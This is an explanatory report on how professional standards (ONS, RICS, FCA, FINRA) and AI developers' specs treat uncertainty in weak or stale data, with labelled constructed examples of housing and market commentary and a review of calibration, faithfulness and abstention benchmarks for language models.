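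An estate agent or mortgage lender could run a better test by adding a range to a random half of its valuations. It could then compare how much clients in each group offer and how often they ask for more evidence or wait. These responses would matter more than clients' trust ratings.

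## What professional standards ask when data are weak, and a commentary written to them

Statisticians, valuers and investment firms had to decide what to tell people about weak data long before language models wrote commentary. Their written standards show what each profession expects of its members, but not how well members comply or whether readers benefit.

### Labels in official statistics

Statisticians can warn readers about a figure in an official table with a single word. "Provisional" means that the agency expects to replace the number when more data arrive, and "revised" means that it has already done so. The UK's Government Statistical Service (2018) tells statisticians to put this information where readers need it, for example by writing "revised" in full instead of "r". It discourages symbols such as asterisks because people can miss them and screen-reading software can fail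 to recognise them. For tables with no room for words, the Government Analysis Function's *Using symbols and shorthand* (2022) offers a consistent shorthand, including p for provisional, c for a value withheld as confidential, u for low reliability and x for a value that is not available.

Such labels would also help a language model, which otherwise has to guess whether a bare dash, like the one BLS printed for October 2025, means a withheld value, a zero or a month that nobody surveyed.

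Statistical agencies withhold figures from small samples partly to protect privacy. If a village has one large employer, the village's average wage may reveal what that firm pays. Agencies also withhold figures that are too unreliable, often judging reliability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. Thresholds vary, but an agency might flag a figure if its coefficient of variation is above about 15% and withhold it above about 30%.

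In the small town with nine sales, the average price has a standard error of 0.35/√9, or about 12%, so an agency might well publish it. The estimated change since the previous quarter is 6%, with a standard error of about 15%. That gives a coefficient of variation of around 250%, which is far too imprecise to meet the same standard. A writer can therefore report roughly what houses sold for, but has no usable figure for how much prices changed.

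Another way to deal with small samples is to combine several periods, but this makes the data older. ONS's *House price statistics for small areas in England and Wales* (2022) gives the median price over a full year of sales and updates it every quarter. The edition for the year ending June 2022 came out on December 16, 2022, when the average sale in it was nearly a year old. Even with a full year of data, the small town would have only about 50 sales, and a comparison with the previous year would still have a 95% margin of roughly 14% either way.

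The same ONS page shows its release date, the next release date and a notice that a newer edition exists. A model that retrieves the page needs to read that notice as well as the prices.

BLS set a good precedent for missing periods when it carried old prices forward for its own calculations but published no index for October 2025. A commentator can also fill a gap to complete a calculation, as long as readers can see which number is the estimate and who made it.

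### A forecast that starts in the past

For many years the Bank of England published its forecast for GDP growth as a fan chart, with coloured bands that spread out over the coming quarters. The darkest band, in the middle, covered the 30% of outcomes that the Bank's policy committee thought most likely, and all the bands together covered 90%. The fan began before the publication date because the committee expected the ONS to revise its growth figures for quarters that had already ended. The inflation chart had no fan over the past because the ONS hardly ever revises the UK consumer price index.

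BEA's average revision of 1.2 percentage points, from the advance estimate to the latest one, allows a rough version for the United States. If revisions follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is

1.2 × √(π/2) ≈ 1.5 points.

The advance estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, so the central 30% band would run from 2.8% to 4.0% and the 90% band from 0.9% to 5.9%. The second estimate, 4.3%, fell outside the 30% band but well inside the 90% band.

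Commentators often hedge their forecasts of next quarter's growth but state last quarter's growth as a fact. A forecast starts from the latest figures, so if those change, the forecast probably should too.

### When a valuer is less certain than usual

Under the Red Book, the valuation standards published by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), property valuers declare "material valuation uncertainty" when unusually weak evidence puts the doubt about a valuation outside "any parameters that might normally be expected and accepted". Every valuation is an estimate, so they don't add a warning for ordinary doubt.

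The current advice, in force since January 31, 2025, lists three common circumstances. The property may be so unusual, or its market so small, that there are few or no relevant sales. The client or the situation may restrict the information available, or a sudden event may have disrupted the market.

A standard caveat is not enough. RICS's *Material valuation uncertainty* (2025) explains that the valuer should also comment on the particular circumstances. The comment should be about the valuation itself, not the general risk that prices may move later. Under the criteria RICS used from 2020 to 2023, a report that didn't mention uncertainty was misleading if the omission led a client to give the valuation more weight than it deserved.

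RICS also says valuers should not disclose material uncertainty by relying on phrases such as "in the region of" or by simply giving a range of values. The advice on phrases is consistent with the experiments in which readers learned almost nothing from "about", but the advice on ranges seems to contradict them, because numerical ranges informed readers better than words did.

A statistician can calculate a range from a known sample or a record of past revisions. When a market has stopped, a valuer may have nothing to calculate one from, and both ends of the range would be guesses. RICS still accepts a mathematical measure of uncertainty if the valuer explains the method and its limitations. It also lets valuers report separate values on stated assumptions, such as one with planning permission and one without. The small town has nine actual sales, so a commentator can calculate a range from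 them and explain where it came from.

### How valuers used the declaration in 2020

On March 17, 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, RICS recommended that valuers include a declaration of material uncertainty in valuations affected by COVID-19. RICS said in the suggested wording, printed by Estates Gazette, that valuers could attach less weight to earlier market evidence. A forum of expert valuers then advised when each part of the UK market had enough evidence for valuers to stop using the declaration.

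| Date | Property for which the forum lifted the general recommendation |
|---|---|
| May 14, 2020 | Some healthcare buildings and food stores |
| June 11 | Warehouses and other industrial property |
| July 7 | Central London offices |
| July 14 | Homes in England |
| August 28 | Homes in Northern Ireland, the last part of the UK |
| September 9 | Everything else, except some property valued on its trade |
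| May 11, 2021 | Hotels and other leisure property |

The general recommendation therefore applied to homes in England for 17 weeks and to hotels for almost 14 months. The forum lifted it before the market was back to normal. In September 2020, sales in many sectors were still very low, but its members thought rent collection and lease negotiations gave valuers enough other evidence. The current Red Book advice keeps this principle and tells valuers to drop the declaration once its cause has gone.

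Hedging for too long does harm. RICS warns that a declaration of uncertainty can have market and regulatory effects. In March 2020, many UK property funds stopped investors from withdrawing money because valuers could no longer price the funds' buildings with confidence. A model's hedge needs an end date for the same reason. If a warning about the 2025 shutdown stays in a prompt for years, it will eventually cast doubt on sound figures.

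The declaration also did little at first to help a lender tell a doubtful valuation from a sound one, because for the first eight weeks the forum had not identified any kind of property that could safely be valued without it. By July 2021 the wording was more useful. RICS's *Impact of COVID-19 on valuation* (2021) allowed valuers in a working market to state that the valuation was not subject to material uncertainty. Where evidence was lacking, they could declare material uncertainty and add that this "does not mean that the valuation(s) cannot be relied upon". A valuer who could not form any opinion of value was expected to turn the job down.

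### Valuers who use AI

Since March 9, 2026, RICS members have also had to follow a standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025). It applies to output that materially affects a surveying service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report. An estate agent's newsletter might therefore fall outside it, even if the standard would cover the same figures in a valuation.

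For each such output, somebody must record in writing whether it is reliable enough to use. The record must list the assumptions and any concerns, including those about the underlying data, and give the reason for each concern and whether anything could reduce it. A named, qualified surveyor accepts responsibility. If the surveyor decides the output isn't fit for purpose, the client must receive that conclusion in writing. Firms must also tell clients in advance when and why they will use AI.

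This is a stronger safeguard than a general promise of human review, such as CNET's, because it leaves a document that somebody can check. It is also slow, so firms that produce large volumes may examine random samples at regular intervals instead. Pullinger and Rowlands don't set a sample size, but the size matters. If 2% of a firm's reports contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 36% of the time. The firm would need to check about 150 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

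### Rules for investment firms

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates what investment firms tell their customers. The FCA's *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications* requires a firm to meet all three of those standards in each communication, taking into account who will read it. The rule covers a fund manager's letter to clients, but not a chatbot's answer to someone's private question about house prices.

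The more detailed rules in the FCA's *COBS 4.5A Communicating with clients*, last updated in October 2025, could almost serve as instructions for a model. Information must be accurate and up to date, and firms may not "disguise, diminish or obscure" important statements or warnings. Firms should also consider whether leaving out a relevant fact would mislead. GPT-5.4-mini's summary misled in this way when it left out Lockheed Martin's warning.

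Anyone who cites past performance must state the reference period and the source. The figures must cover complete 12-month periods, usually for at least five years, so a firm can't pick the three months in which its fund did best. Past performance normally can't be the most prominent feature of the communication.

A firm that gives information on future performance needs reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and it has to show both good and bad scenarios. Under FCA guidance, if it can't get the data, it should not give the information, which is the closest of the professional rules here to an instruction to abstain.

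American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and the government oversees. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, has a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). That section, FINRA's *GenAI*, creates no new duties. Existing rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker is still responsible for a misleading market summary written by a model.

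FINRA found that firms used generative AI most often to summarise text and extract information. It warned about invented statements presented as fact, inaccurate market data and outdated training data. Firms may want to test their models for accuracy, keep prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people check the results regularly. For market commentary, they should also record which release of the data the model used. Otherwise an editor who finds "3.4%" in an old report can't tell whether the model invented it or copied an estimate that BEA later replaced.

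The advice has become more pressing as more firms use generative AI. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported that a quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use it, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's 2027 report also warns that AI agents, which carry out several steps with little human involvement, can compound hallucinated errors. For example, an agent could look up a wrong growth rate, build a forecast on it and then write to clients.

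### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers publish their own standards for what a model should tell people. OpenAI calls its standard, the Model Spec, a "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The first version, in 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among a model's default behaviours (*On OpenAI's Model Spec*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says the Spec still sets defaults on honesty and factuality, and introduces tests of how well models follow it.

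The 2024 and 2025 versions ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, this ranking gives a hedge some value. It also puts no answer above a hedged wrong one, so if prices had fallen, "prices probably rose about 6%" would be worse than no figure. An AI system that declines to give a figure can still write "Nine sales are too few to show which way prices went", which is a confident right answer to a slightly different question.

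Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and "plays a crucial role in our training process". One form of honesty it requires is calibration. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, so needless hedging breaks the norm just as bluffing does. The reason, in a passage thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to "be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us".

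Matching words to confidence is not enough if the confidence is misplaced. A model with high confidence that high mortgage rates caused a fall in prices could state this plainly and report its confidence accurately, even if the evidence were weak. Under the constitution, confidence should also be based on evidence and sound reasoning. But both companies' documents are general, so a publisher of market commentary will have to add its own rules about dates, samples and causes.

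### Six working rules

The table turns these practices into rules for commentary, with a check that ordinary software could run on each.

| Rule | Closest professional practice | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| State the as-of date beside the figure | ONS release dates; the FCA's rule on reference periods and sources | Does every figure have a period, a source and a release date? |
| Give the sample size and a range | Low-reliability labels; fan charts | Does every local average come with both? |
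| Separate reported causes from the writer's guesses | Attribution in news reporting | Does every cause have a named source or a label? |
| Name what is missing | Labels for unavailable values; RICS's specific commentary | Which expected releases are absent from the input? |
| Abstain when the data support no direction | The FCA's guidance on future performance; valuers who decline work | Does the text use "rose" or "fell" when the range includes zero? |
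| Say what release would settle the matter | ONS's notice of the next release | Does the date match the agency's calendar? |

Professional standards are least helpful on how to explain price moves. RICS and the FCA require reasons and objective data for a valuation or a projection, but neither has a rule for claims about why a price moved, such as "shares fell as investors worried about rates". The case for the third rule comes mainly from the research on unexplained price moves and from the J.P. Morgan tests.

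The fifth rule needs some judgement. If the nine sales were the only evidence and were a random sample, the chance that prices had risen would be about 65%, so a writer could defend "probably rose" on the arithmetic. But that calculation doesn't account for a systematic change in the mix of houses, and many readers would take "probably" to mean more than 65%. A writer who has only a headline to work with should leave the direction out.

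### The town with nine sales, written three ways

These paragraphs are constructed examples. The writer has the town's sales records, a regional price index and a remark from a local estate agent. The first version is overconfident:

> House prices in the town climbed 6% in the third quarter as buyers rushed to secure homes near the new railway station. With sales down from 16 to 9, tight supply is pushing values up, and sellers can look forward to further gains in the new year.

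Only the fall in sales can be stated this confidently, because it is a count. The 6% is calculated correctly, but "house prices climbed" applies an average of nine sales to every home in town. The claim about the station is one agent's opinion presented as a finding. "Tight supply" is a guess worded as a deduction, since sales also fall when there are fewer buyers. The forecast has no data behind it.

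Asking for more caution, without saying about what, might produce something like this:

> Property prices in the town may have changed in recent months, although housing data can have limitations. Conditions could differ between areas, and past trends may not continue. This is general information only, and readers should seek professional advice.

Nothing here is false, and a reader learns nothing. The paragraph would suit any town in any year, which is exactly the kind of stock caveat RICS rejects. It has also thrown away the things the writer did know, including the number of sales. Here is a sound version:

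> Nine homes sold in the town between July and September 2026, according to sales records as of December 1. That is too few to show whether prices rose or fell. Their average price was 6% higher than that of the 16 homes sold in the previous quarter, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 20% fall to a 41% rise, and the records do not show whether the nine homes were larger. Prices across the region rose 0.5%. A local agent says a new railway station has attracted buyers, but these sales cannot confirm that. The next regional index comes out in late February, though the town's own sales will probably remain too few to show how local prices are moving.

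The most important finding is now in the second sentence, before the 6%, so a reader who stops there won't take away the wrong number. The writer also explains what causes the range. The agent's explanation is still included, because readers may want to know what people are saying, but the writer attributes it to the agent. The writer also identifies the size of the homes as the missing information that could change the result most.

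The regional figure does more work than the town's. Suppose that in a typical quarter the price change in a town differs from the regional change by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The nine sales have a standard error of about 14.6 points, so a standard weighted average gives them a weight of

3²/(3² + 14.6²) ≈ 0.04.

The best estimate for the town is then about 0.7%, from 0.5 + 0.04 × (5.8 − 0.5), where 5.8 is the 6% rise in log points. The local sales moved the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points. A writer who tells readers that prices are probably edging up should give the region as the reason.

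The last two sentences avoid the easy mistake of promising that next quarter's figures will give a clearer picture. Another handful of sales will not separate a 6% rise from chance. Readers should also know when no coming release will settle a question. They could learn more from recent sales of similar houses nearby.

The sound version is more than twice as long as the overconfident one. When space is short, its first two sentences are enough.

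### A share that fell for no known reason

In this constructed example, a retailer's shares fell from $42.00 to $41.25 on Thursday, December 3, 2026. An overconfident summary would be "The retailer's shares slid 1.8% as investors worried about consumer spending." An over-hedged one would be "The shares may have experienced some weakness, possibly reflecting a range of factors." The price is a matter of record, so "may" is wrong, and the range of factors is only an unsupported cause made vague. A sound version keeps the number firm and admits that the cause is unknown:

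> The retailer's shares closed down 1.8% at $41.25 on Thursday, December 3. The wider market fell 0.3%. The company made no announcement that day, and a search of its filings and two news services at 6 p.m. found no report that explains the fall.

The market's fall is included because it limits how much a general explanation could cover. The details of the search also matter, because a model with only a price table has no basis for writing "there was no news". It should write "the data supplied include prices but no news". If an analyst did blame consumer spending, the writer could add that and name the analyst, though it would be wise to look for a second opinion first, because newspapers have often disagreed about the cause of the same jump.

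### A summary without the latest release

The last constructed example uses real growth figures. In early December 2026, a user asks a model how the US economy is doing and supplies a file that ends on November 1. The overconfident answer is "The US economy is growing at 3.4%." The over-hedged answer is "Economic data are often revised, so it is not possible to say how the economy is performing." A sound answer would be:

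> The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September 2026, according to BEA's first estimate, published on October 29. The data supplied end on November 1, so they do not include the second estimate, which was due in late November. Early estimates usually get the direction of growth right, but the rate often changes by half a point or more. It's worth checking BEA's latest release before using this figure.

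The overconfident answer describes a finished quarter in the present tense and leaves out the source and date. It was also wrong by December, because BEA had raised the figure to 4.3%. The over-hedged answer implies that a revision of about a percentage point could reveal a recession, although early estimates rarely get the direction of growth wrong. Every sentence in the sound answer was still true after the revision.

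If the model can search, it should fetch the new estimate and drop the warning that it is missing. The writer also has to distinguish a release that is missing from the file from one that does not exist. For October 2025 inflation, "check the latest release" would send readers looking for a number that BLS never published.

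## Measuring whether a model's hedges match its data

A publisher that adopted rules like these would still need to know whether its model followed them. Suppose a model writes that prices in a town "probably rose 6%". An evaluator could check whether prices did rise, whether claims the model calls probable usually turn out to be true, and whether the model was uncertain. A model can do well on one check and badly on another, and it can pass all three with old or thin data because none of them compares the hedge with the data behind it.

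### Accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

Accuracy is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims checked. The evaluator has to decide how to treat abstentions. Counting them as failures rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, while leaving them out lets a model raise its accuracy by answering only easy questions.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. To find the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its claims that proved true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better on both measures.

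As an example, suppose a model makes ten forecasts that house prices in a region will rise next quarter.

| Stated chance of a rise | Forecasts | Prices rose | Share that rose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error is 15 points. The Brier score is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.225.

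Another model might give a 60% chance of a rise all ten times. Prices rose in six cases out of ten, so its calibration error is zero. But its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's, because it doesn't distinguish the cases where a rise was more likely from the rest. An evaluator who reported only the calibration error would prefer this model, even though it makes the same forecast for every region.

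Ten forecasts are also too few to judge either model. A perfectly calibrated model would get at least one of five 90% forecasts wrong about 41% of the time. Showing that a 10-point shortfall was more than chance would take about 35 independent 90% forecasts, and more if the forecasts cover neighbouring regions, whose prices tend to move together.

Faithfulness compares a model's wording with its own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a reply into separate assertions and defined its faithfulness as

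1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think an assertion is to be true, judging only by its wording. The researchers had another language model estimate it. To measure confidence, they asked the model being tested the same question 20 more times and took the share of new answers that did not contradict the assertion.

Suppose a reply states without hedging that prices rose 2% and that lower mortgage rates caused the rise. Of 20 new answers, one contradicts the figure and 12 contradict the cause, so the model's confidence is 0.95 in the figure and 0.40 in the cause. Both assertions have a decisiveness of 1, so faithfulness is 1 − (0.05 + 0.60)/2, or 0.675. If the model had instead written "possibly because of lower mortgage rates", and readers took that to mean 50%, the score would rise to 1 − (0.05 + 0.10)/2, or 0.925.

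A faithful model can still be wrong. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness and calibration in 16 models and found mostly weak or moderate links between them. Some methods for improving calibration made the wording less faithful.

### How faithful are current models?

A model that is usually sure of its answers could get a high average faithfulness score without ever hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten confidence bands and gave each band equal weight. On this adjusted score, cMFG, a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

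The models tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they stated everything without hedging. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70. In Liu and colleagues' larger test, average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask for hedges and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

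The same paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but such a model can score much higher. Suppose readers take every assertion a model makes to have a 50% chance of being true. Averaged across the whole range of confidence, its wording is off by 0.25, so it scores 0.75. That is above the usual range for leading models, even though its hedges carry no information about its confidence. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the hedges vary with confidence. When Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets, the correlation was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

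A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, so a publisher could learn how much confidence the word reflects. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets by calculating each model's average confidence when it used each phrase. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. A publisher that learned how much confidence "likely" reflects in GPT-5's trivia answers could not assume that it reflects the same confidence in a housing report. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages transferred better, with an error of 0.12, but the ranking of its phrases by confidence was only loosely similar from one dataset to another.

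The result also depends on how the evaluator measures confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to the same chains of reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence of the model QwQ-32B was 0.82 when measured from its internal states, 0.70 from repeated sampling and 0.61 from the probabilities of its words. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Repeated sampling was the most robust signal tested in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer each question many times.

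None of these methods would catch a stale figure in a user's file. If the file gives third-quarter growth as 3.4%, a model will probably repeat it in all 20 new answers. Stating that figure without a hedge would then score 1 for faithfulness, even though BEA has since published 4.3%. Thin data cause the same problem, because a model can correctly calculate a 6% rise from nine sales every time.

### What the existing tests would miss

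*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models decline questions they can't answer. In one group of questions, on stale information, a question counts as unanswerable if the right answer has changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among the models tested. In this group, models that got more of the answerable questions right tended to abstain less often on the unanswerable ones. Across the whole benchmark, models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often than the versions without it.

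AbstentionBench would penalise a model that gave an old growth rate from memory without a warning. But it doesn't test whether a model notices that a table in the prompt is out of date. It also counts a caveat as an abstention, so "3.4% by the first estimate, which may have changed" would score the same as "I don't know". The published results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1.

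More recent scores are available for AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions that models answered without search or other tools. The index is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions,

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested in November 2025. The best score then was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 67, with 79% of answers correct.

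Most of that gain seems to come from answering more questions correctly, not from abstaining better. If the formula is unchanged, an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79% imply that Fable 5.2 answered 12% of questions wrongly and either declined or gave partly correct answers to the other 9%. So when it didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time (12/21), compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

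Jackson and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis now weights accuracy twice as heavily as avoiding hallucinations in its overall ranking of models.

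Tests of financial search are closer to market commentary. FinSearchComp requires models to extract figures from reports, combine several searches and distinguish similar financial measures, according to the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026). FinSearchBench-24, introduced in *An Agent Framework for Real-Time Financial Information Searching with Large Language Models* (2025), ties each question to a particular time. Without a date, an answer key can go stale, and a newly revised figure may be marked wrong. But FinSearchBench-24's questions are multiple choice, according to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search in Large Language Models* (2025), so the test doesn't measure whether a model would state the date of a figure in its own prose.

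*FinFIRST* (2026) also examines the evidence behind each answer. Its 123 tasks have detailed marking criteria. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on individual criteria, 87.6%, but its strict pass rate was 69.1%. Across all models, 17.5% of attempts with a correct final answer lacked a complete chain of evidence. An editor would struggle to check how old the figures in those answers were.

*FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025) removed the relevant numbers from financial documents, so the right response was "None", and recorded whether the model called itself certain. Among the 2025 models tested, between 15.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 37.8% (Llama 4) of responses were invented figures that the model called certain. Models called at least 79% of their invented figures certain, so their stated certainty would have given readers little warning. All the questions in this part of the test are unanswerable,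 so a model that always answered "None" would look perfect.

The table shows how each measure would treat a reply that correctly quotes 3.4% from an old source and gives no date.

| Measure | What the model receives | Would it catch the stale figure? |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench, stale questions | A question | Only if the figure came from memory |
| AA-Omniscience | A question, with no tools | No |
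| FinSearchComp and FinSearchBench-24 | A question and search tools | Yes, if the answer key has the newer figure |
| FinFIRST | A task and search tools | Only if the marking criteria cover the release |
| FinTrust, missing figures | A document with figures removed | No |
| Faithfulness score | The same question many times | No |

### Finding confident errors in financial answers

Editors need a way to identify which of today's paragraphs to check, which a benchmark of the whole model doesn't provide. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (Zhao, Sun and Xu, 2026) surveys the available methods: checking claims against evidence, reading confidence from a model's probabilities or internal states, comparing repeated answers, comparing several models, and producing a statistical range for a forecast. The survey found only 24 finance studies that tested such methods quantitatively,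 and only one of them dealt with financial analysis and advice, the category closest to market commentary.

The easiest way to check a model's confidence is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes, but a model can misread a table the same way every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how many errors this check misses. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a set of calculations based on company filings, and Wang resampled their answers eight times. When all eight new answers matched the original, the original was still wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model.

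A model's internal states may contain a better warning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to state this in their answers. Wang trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict errors from the numbers inside each model as it wrote, and compared it with signals from the model's output, such as word probabilities and its own judgement of whether its answer was true.

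| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous but wrong, as a share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Ranking score on unanimous answers, probe | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Ranking score on unanimous answers, best output signal | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Errors found by reviewing 20% of answers, probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Errors found by reviewing 20% of answers, model's own judgement | 37% | 36% | 32% |

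As in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the ranking score measures how well a method separates wrong answers from right ones, and guessing would score 0.5. However, in a pilot, a probe trained on a model with random weights reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text, so the real probes' advantage over a fair baseline is smaller than their margin over 0.5.

Checking a random 20% of answers would find 20% of the errors, so the probe could more than double what an editor catches with the same effort. But only firms that run their own models can use it, because it needs access to the model's internals. It also has to be retrained for each kind of task. A probe trained on FinQA did worse on TAT-QA, another set of questions about company reports, and vice versa. The probe's advantage was smaller for errors in which the model picked the wrong item or period, the kind most like using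 a stale figure.

*Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) tests another signal, how much the supplied evidence raises the probability of the model's answer. If a filing makes the answer no more likely, the model may be ignoring the filing. On 200 answers, a detector that combined this signal with several related measures had a ranking score of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for disagreement between repeated answers alone. Claude 3 Haiku did not provide its word probabilities, so Singha estimated them, and the score fell to 0.59.

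The 0.89 may not hold for real commentary. Singha created the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by changing a number or swapping a company name. Each correct answer and its altered copy share a question and a source, so a check based on repeated answers to that question would be unlikely to distinguish them, which could explain the 0.50. The 92% cut in hallucinations in the paper's title applies when the detector accepts only the safest 30% of answers. With 200 answers, that means about two errors among the 60 accepted, instead of 26.

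Neither Wang nor Singha tested stale data. A detector that rewards agreement with the evidence might favour an old figure that the model copied accurately. Zhao and colleagues recommend that financial systems also check a document's version and whether it was available at the relevant time. These checks don't require measuring the model's confidence.

### A proposed paired test

The test proposed here, which nobody has reported running, would keep the request the same and change only the data, so any change in hedging must come from the data or from chance. Researchers already use a simple form of this idea. For example, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs answerable questions with versions that lack necessary information.

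Each prompt would ask for 100 words on how house prices are doing in an invented town, so that the model could not rely on memory. It would supply today's date and a small table with the average price this quarter and last quarter, the number of sales, the spread of prices and the date on which the data end. Three things would vary:

- the age of the data (one week, three months or eighteen months)
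- the number of sales in each quarter (9, 90 or 900)
- whether last quarter's average price is missing

These combine to give 18 versions. Every complete table shows a 6% rise in prices. With the same spread as the small town with nine sales, the evidence for a rise would be as follows.

| Sales in each quarter | 95% interval | Chance that prices rose |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −23% to +46% | 64% |
| 90 | −4% to +17% | 87% |
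| 900 | +3% to +9% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that the sales are a random sample and that the writer has no other evidence. It gives the evaluator a target for the wording. Yona and colleagues' formula can then measure how well a hedge fits the data, with the chance in the table replacing the model's own confidence:

fit to the data = 1 − |decisiveness − chance supported by the data|.

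If a report based on nine sales left readers 95% sure that prices had risen, the fit would be 1 − |0.95 − 0.64|, or 0.69. A reply that didn't say whether prices had risen or fallen could be scored 0.5 for decisiveness, which would make its fit 0.86.

The evaluator would score four things:

- **As-of dates:** the share of replies that state when the data end.
- **Response to data quality:** how much decisiveness rises between 9 and 900 sales. The target is about 0.36.
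- **Unsupported causes:** the share of replies that explain the price change. The table contains no causes, so any explanation counts, even a hedged one.
- **Over-hedging:** the share of replies that cast doubt on the rise when the data are a week old, complete and based on 900 sales.

The evaluator should score claims about the period the data cover separately from claims about the present, because data don't become less reliable about their own period as they age. If 900 sales from a quarter eighteen months ago show that prices rose, a model should still state flatly that prices rose in that quarter, but not that they "are rising". When last quarter's price is missing, the model can't calculate the change, so a good reply would give the current average and name the missing figure rather than invent a percentage change.

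### Why a model that always hedges should fail

Only one of the 18 versions has fresh, ample and complete data. The data in the other 17 are old, thin or incomplete, so a good reply needs some hedge or omission. If the evaluator simply averaged all the versions, a model that always hedged would score very well. The table shows how three imaginary models would do if the evaluator marked each reply right or wrong on whether it hedged when it should.

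| | Never hedges | Always hedges | Hedges only when the data are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 17 weak versions | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Right on the one strong version | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all 18 versions | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| Average with weak and strong data weighted equally | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Rise in decisiveness from 9 to 900 sales | 0 | 0 | about 0.36 |

With equal weights, the model that always hedges scores no better than the one that never does. Readers can't learn anything about the data from either model's wording, since it is the same for 9 sales as for 900.

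The strong version has half the weight, so it needs more replies than the others. A measured over-hedging rate of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way with 40 replies, and about 5 points with 400.

### How far to trust a model grader

People can't mark thousands of replies, so evaluators usually use another language model to grade them. Its reliability depends heavily on what it is grading. In the J.P. Morgan tests, the correlation between automated and expert consistency scores was 0.33, which means the automated scores could account for only about 11% of the variation in the experts' scores. The correlation may be low partly because the reports were similar in quality, which would make them hard for any grader to rank, but it is too low for the automated scores to be used to choose between two models.

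Graders have done better on narrower tasks.

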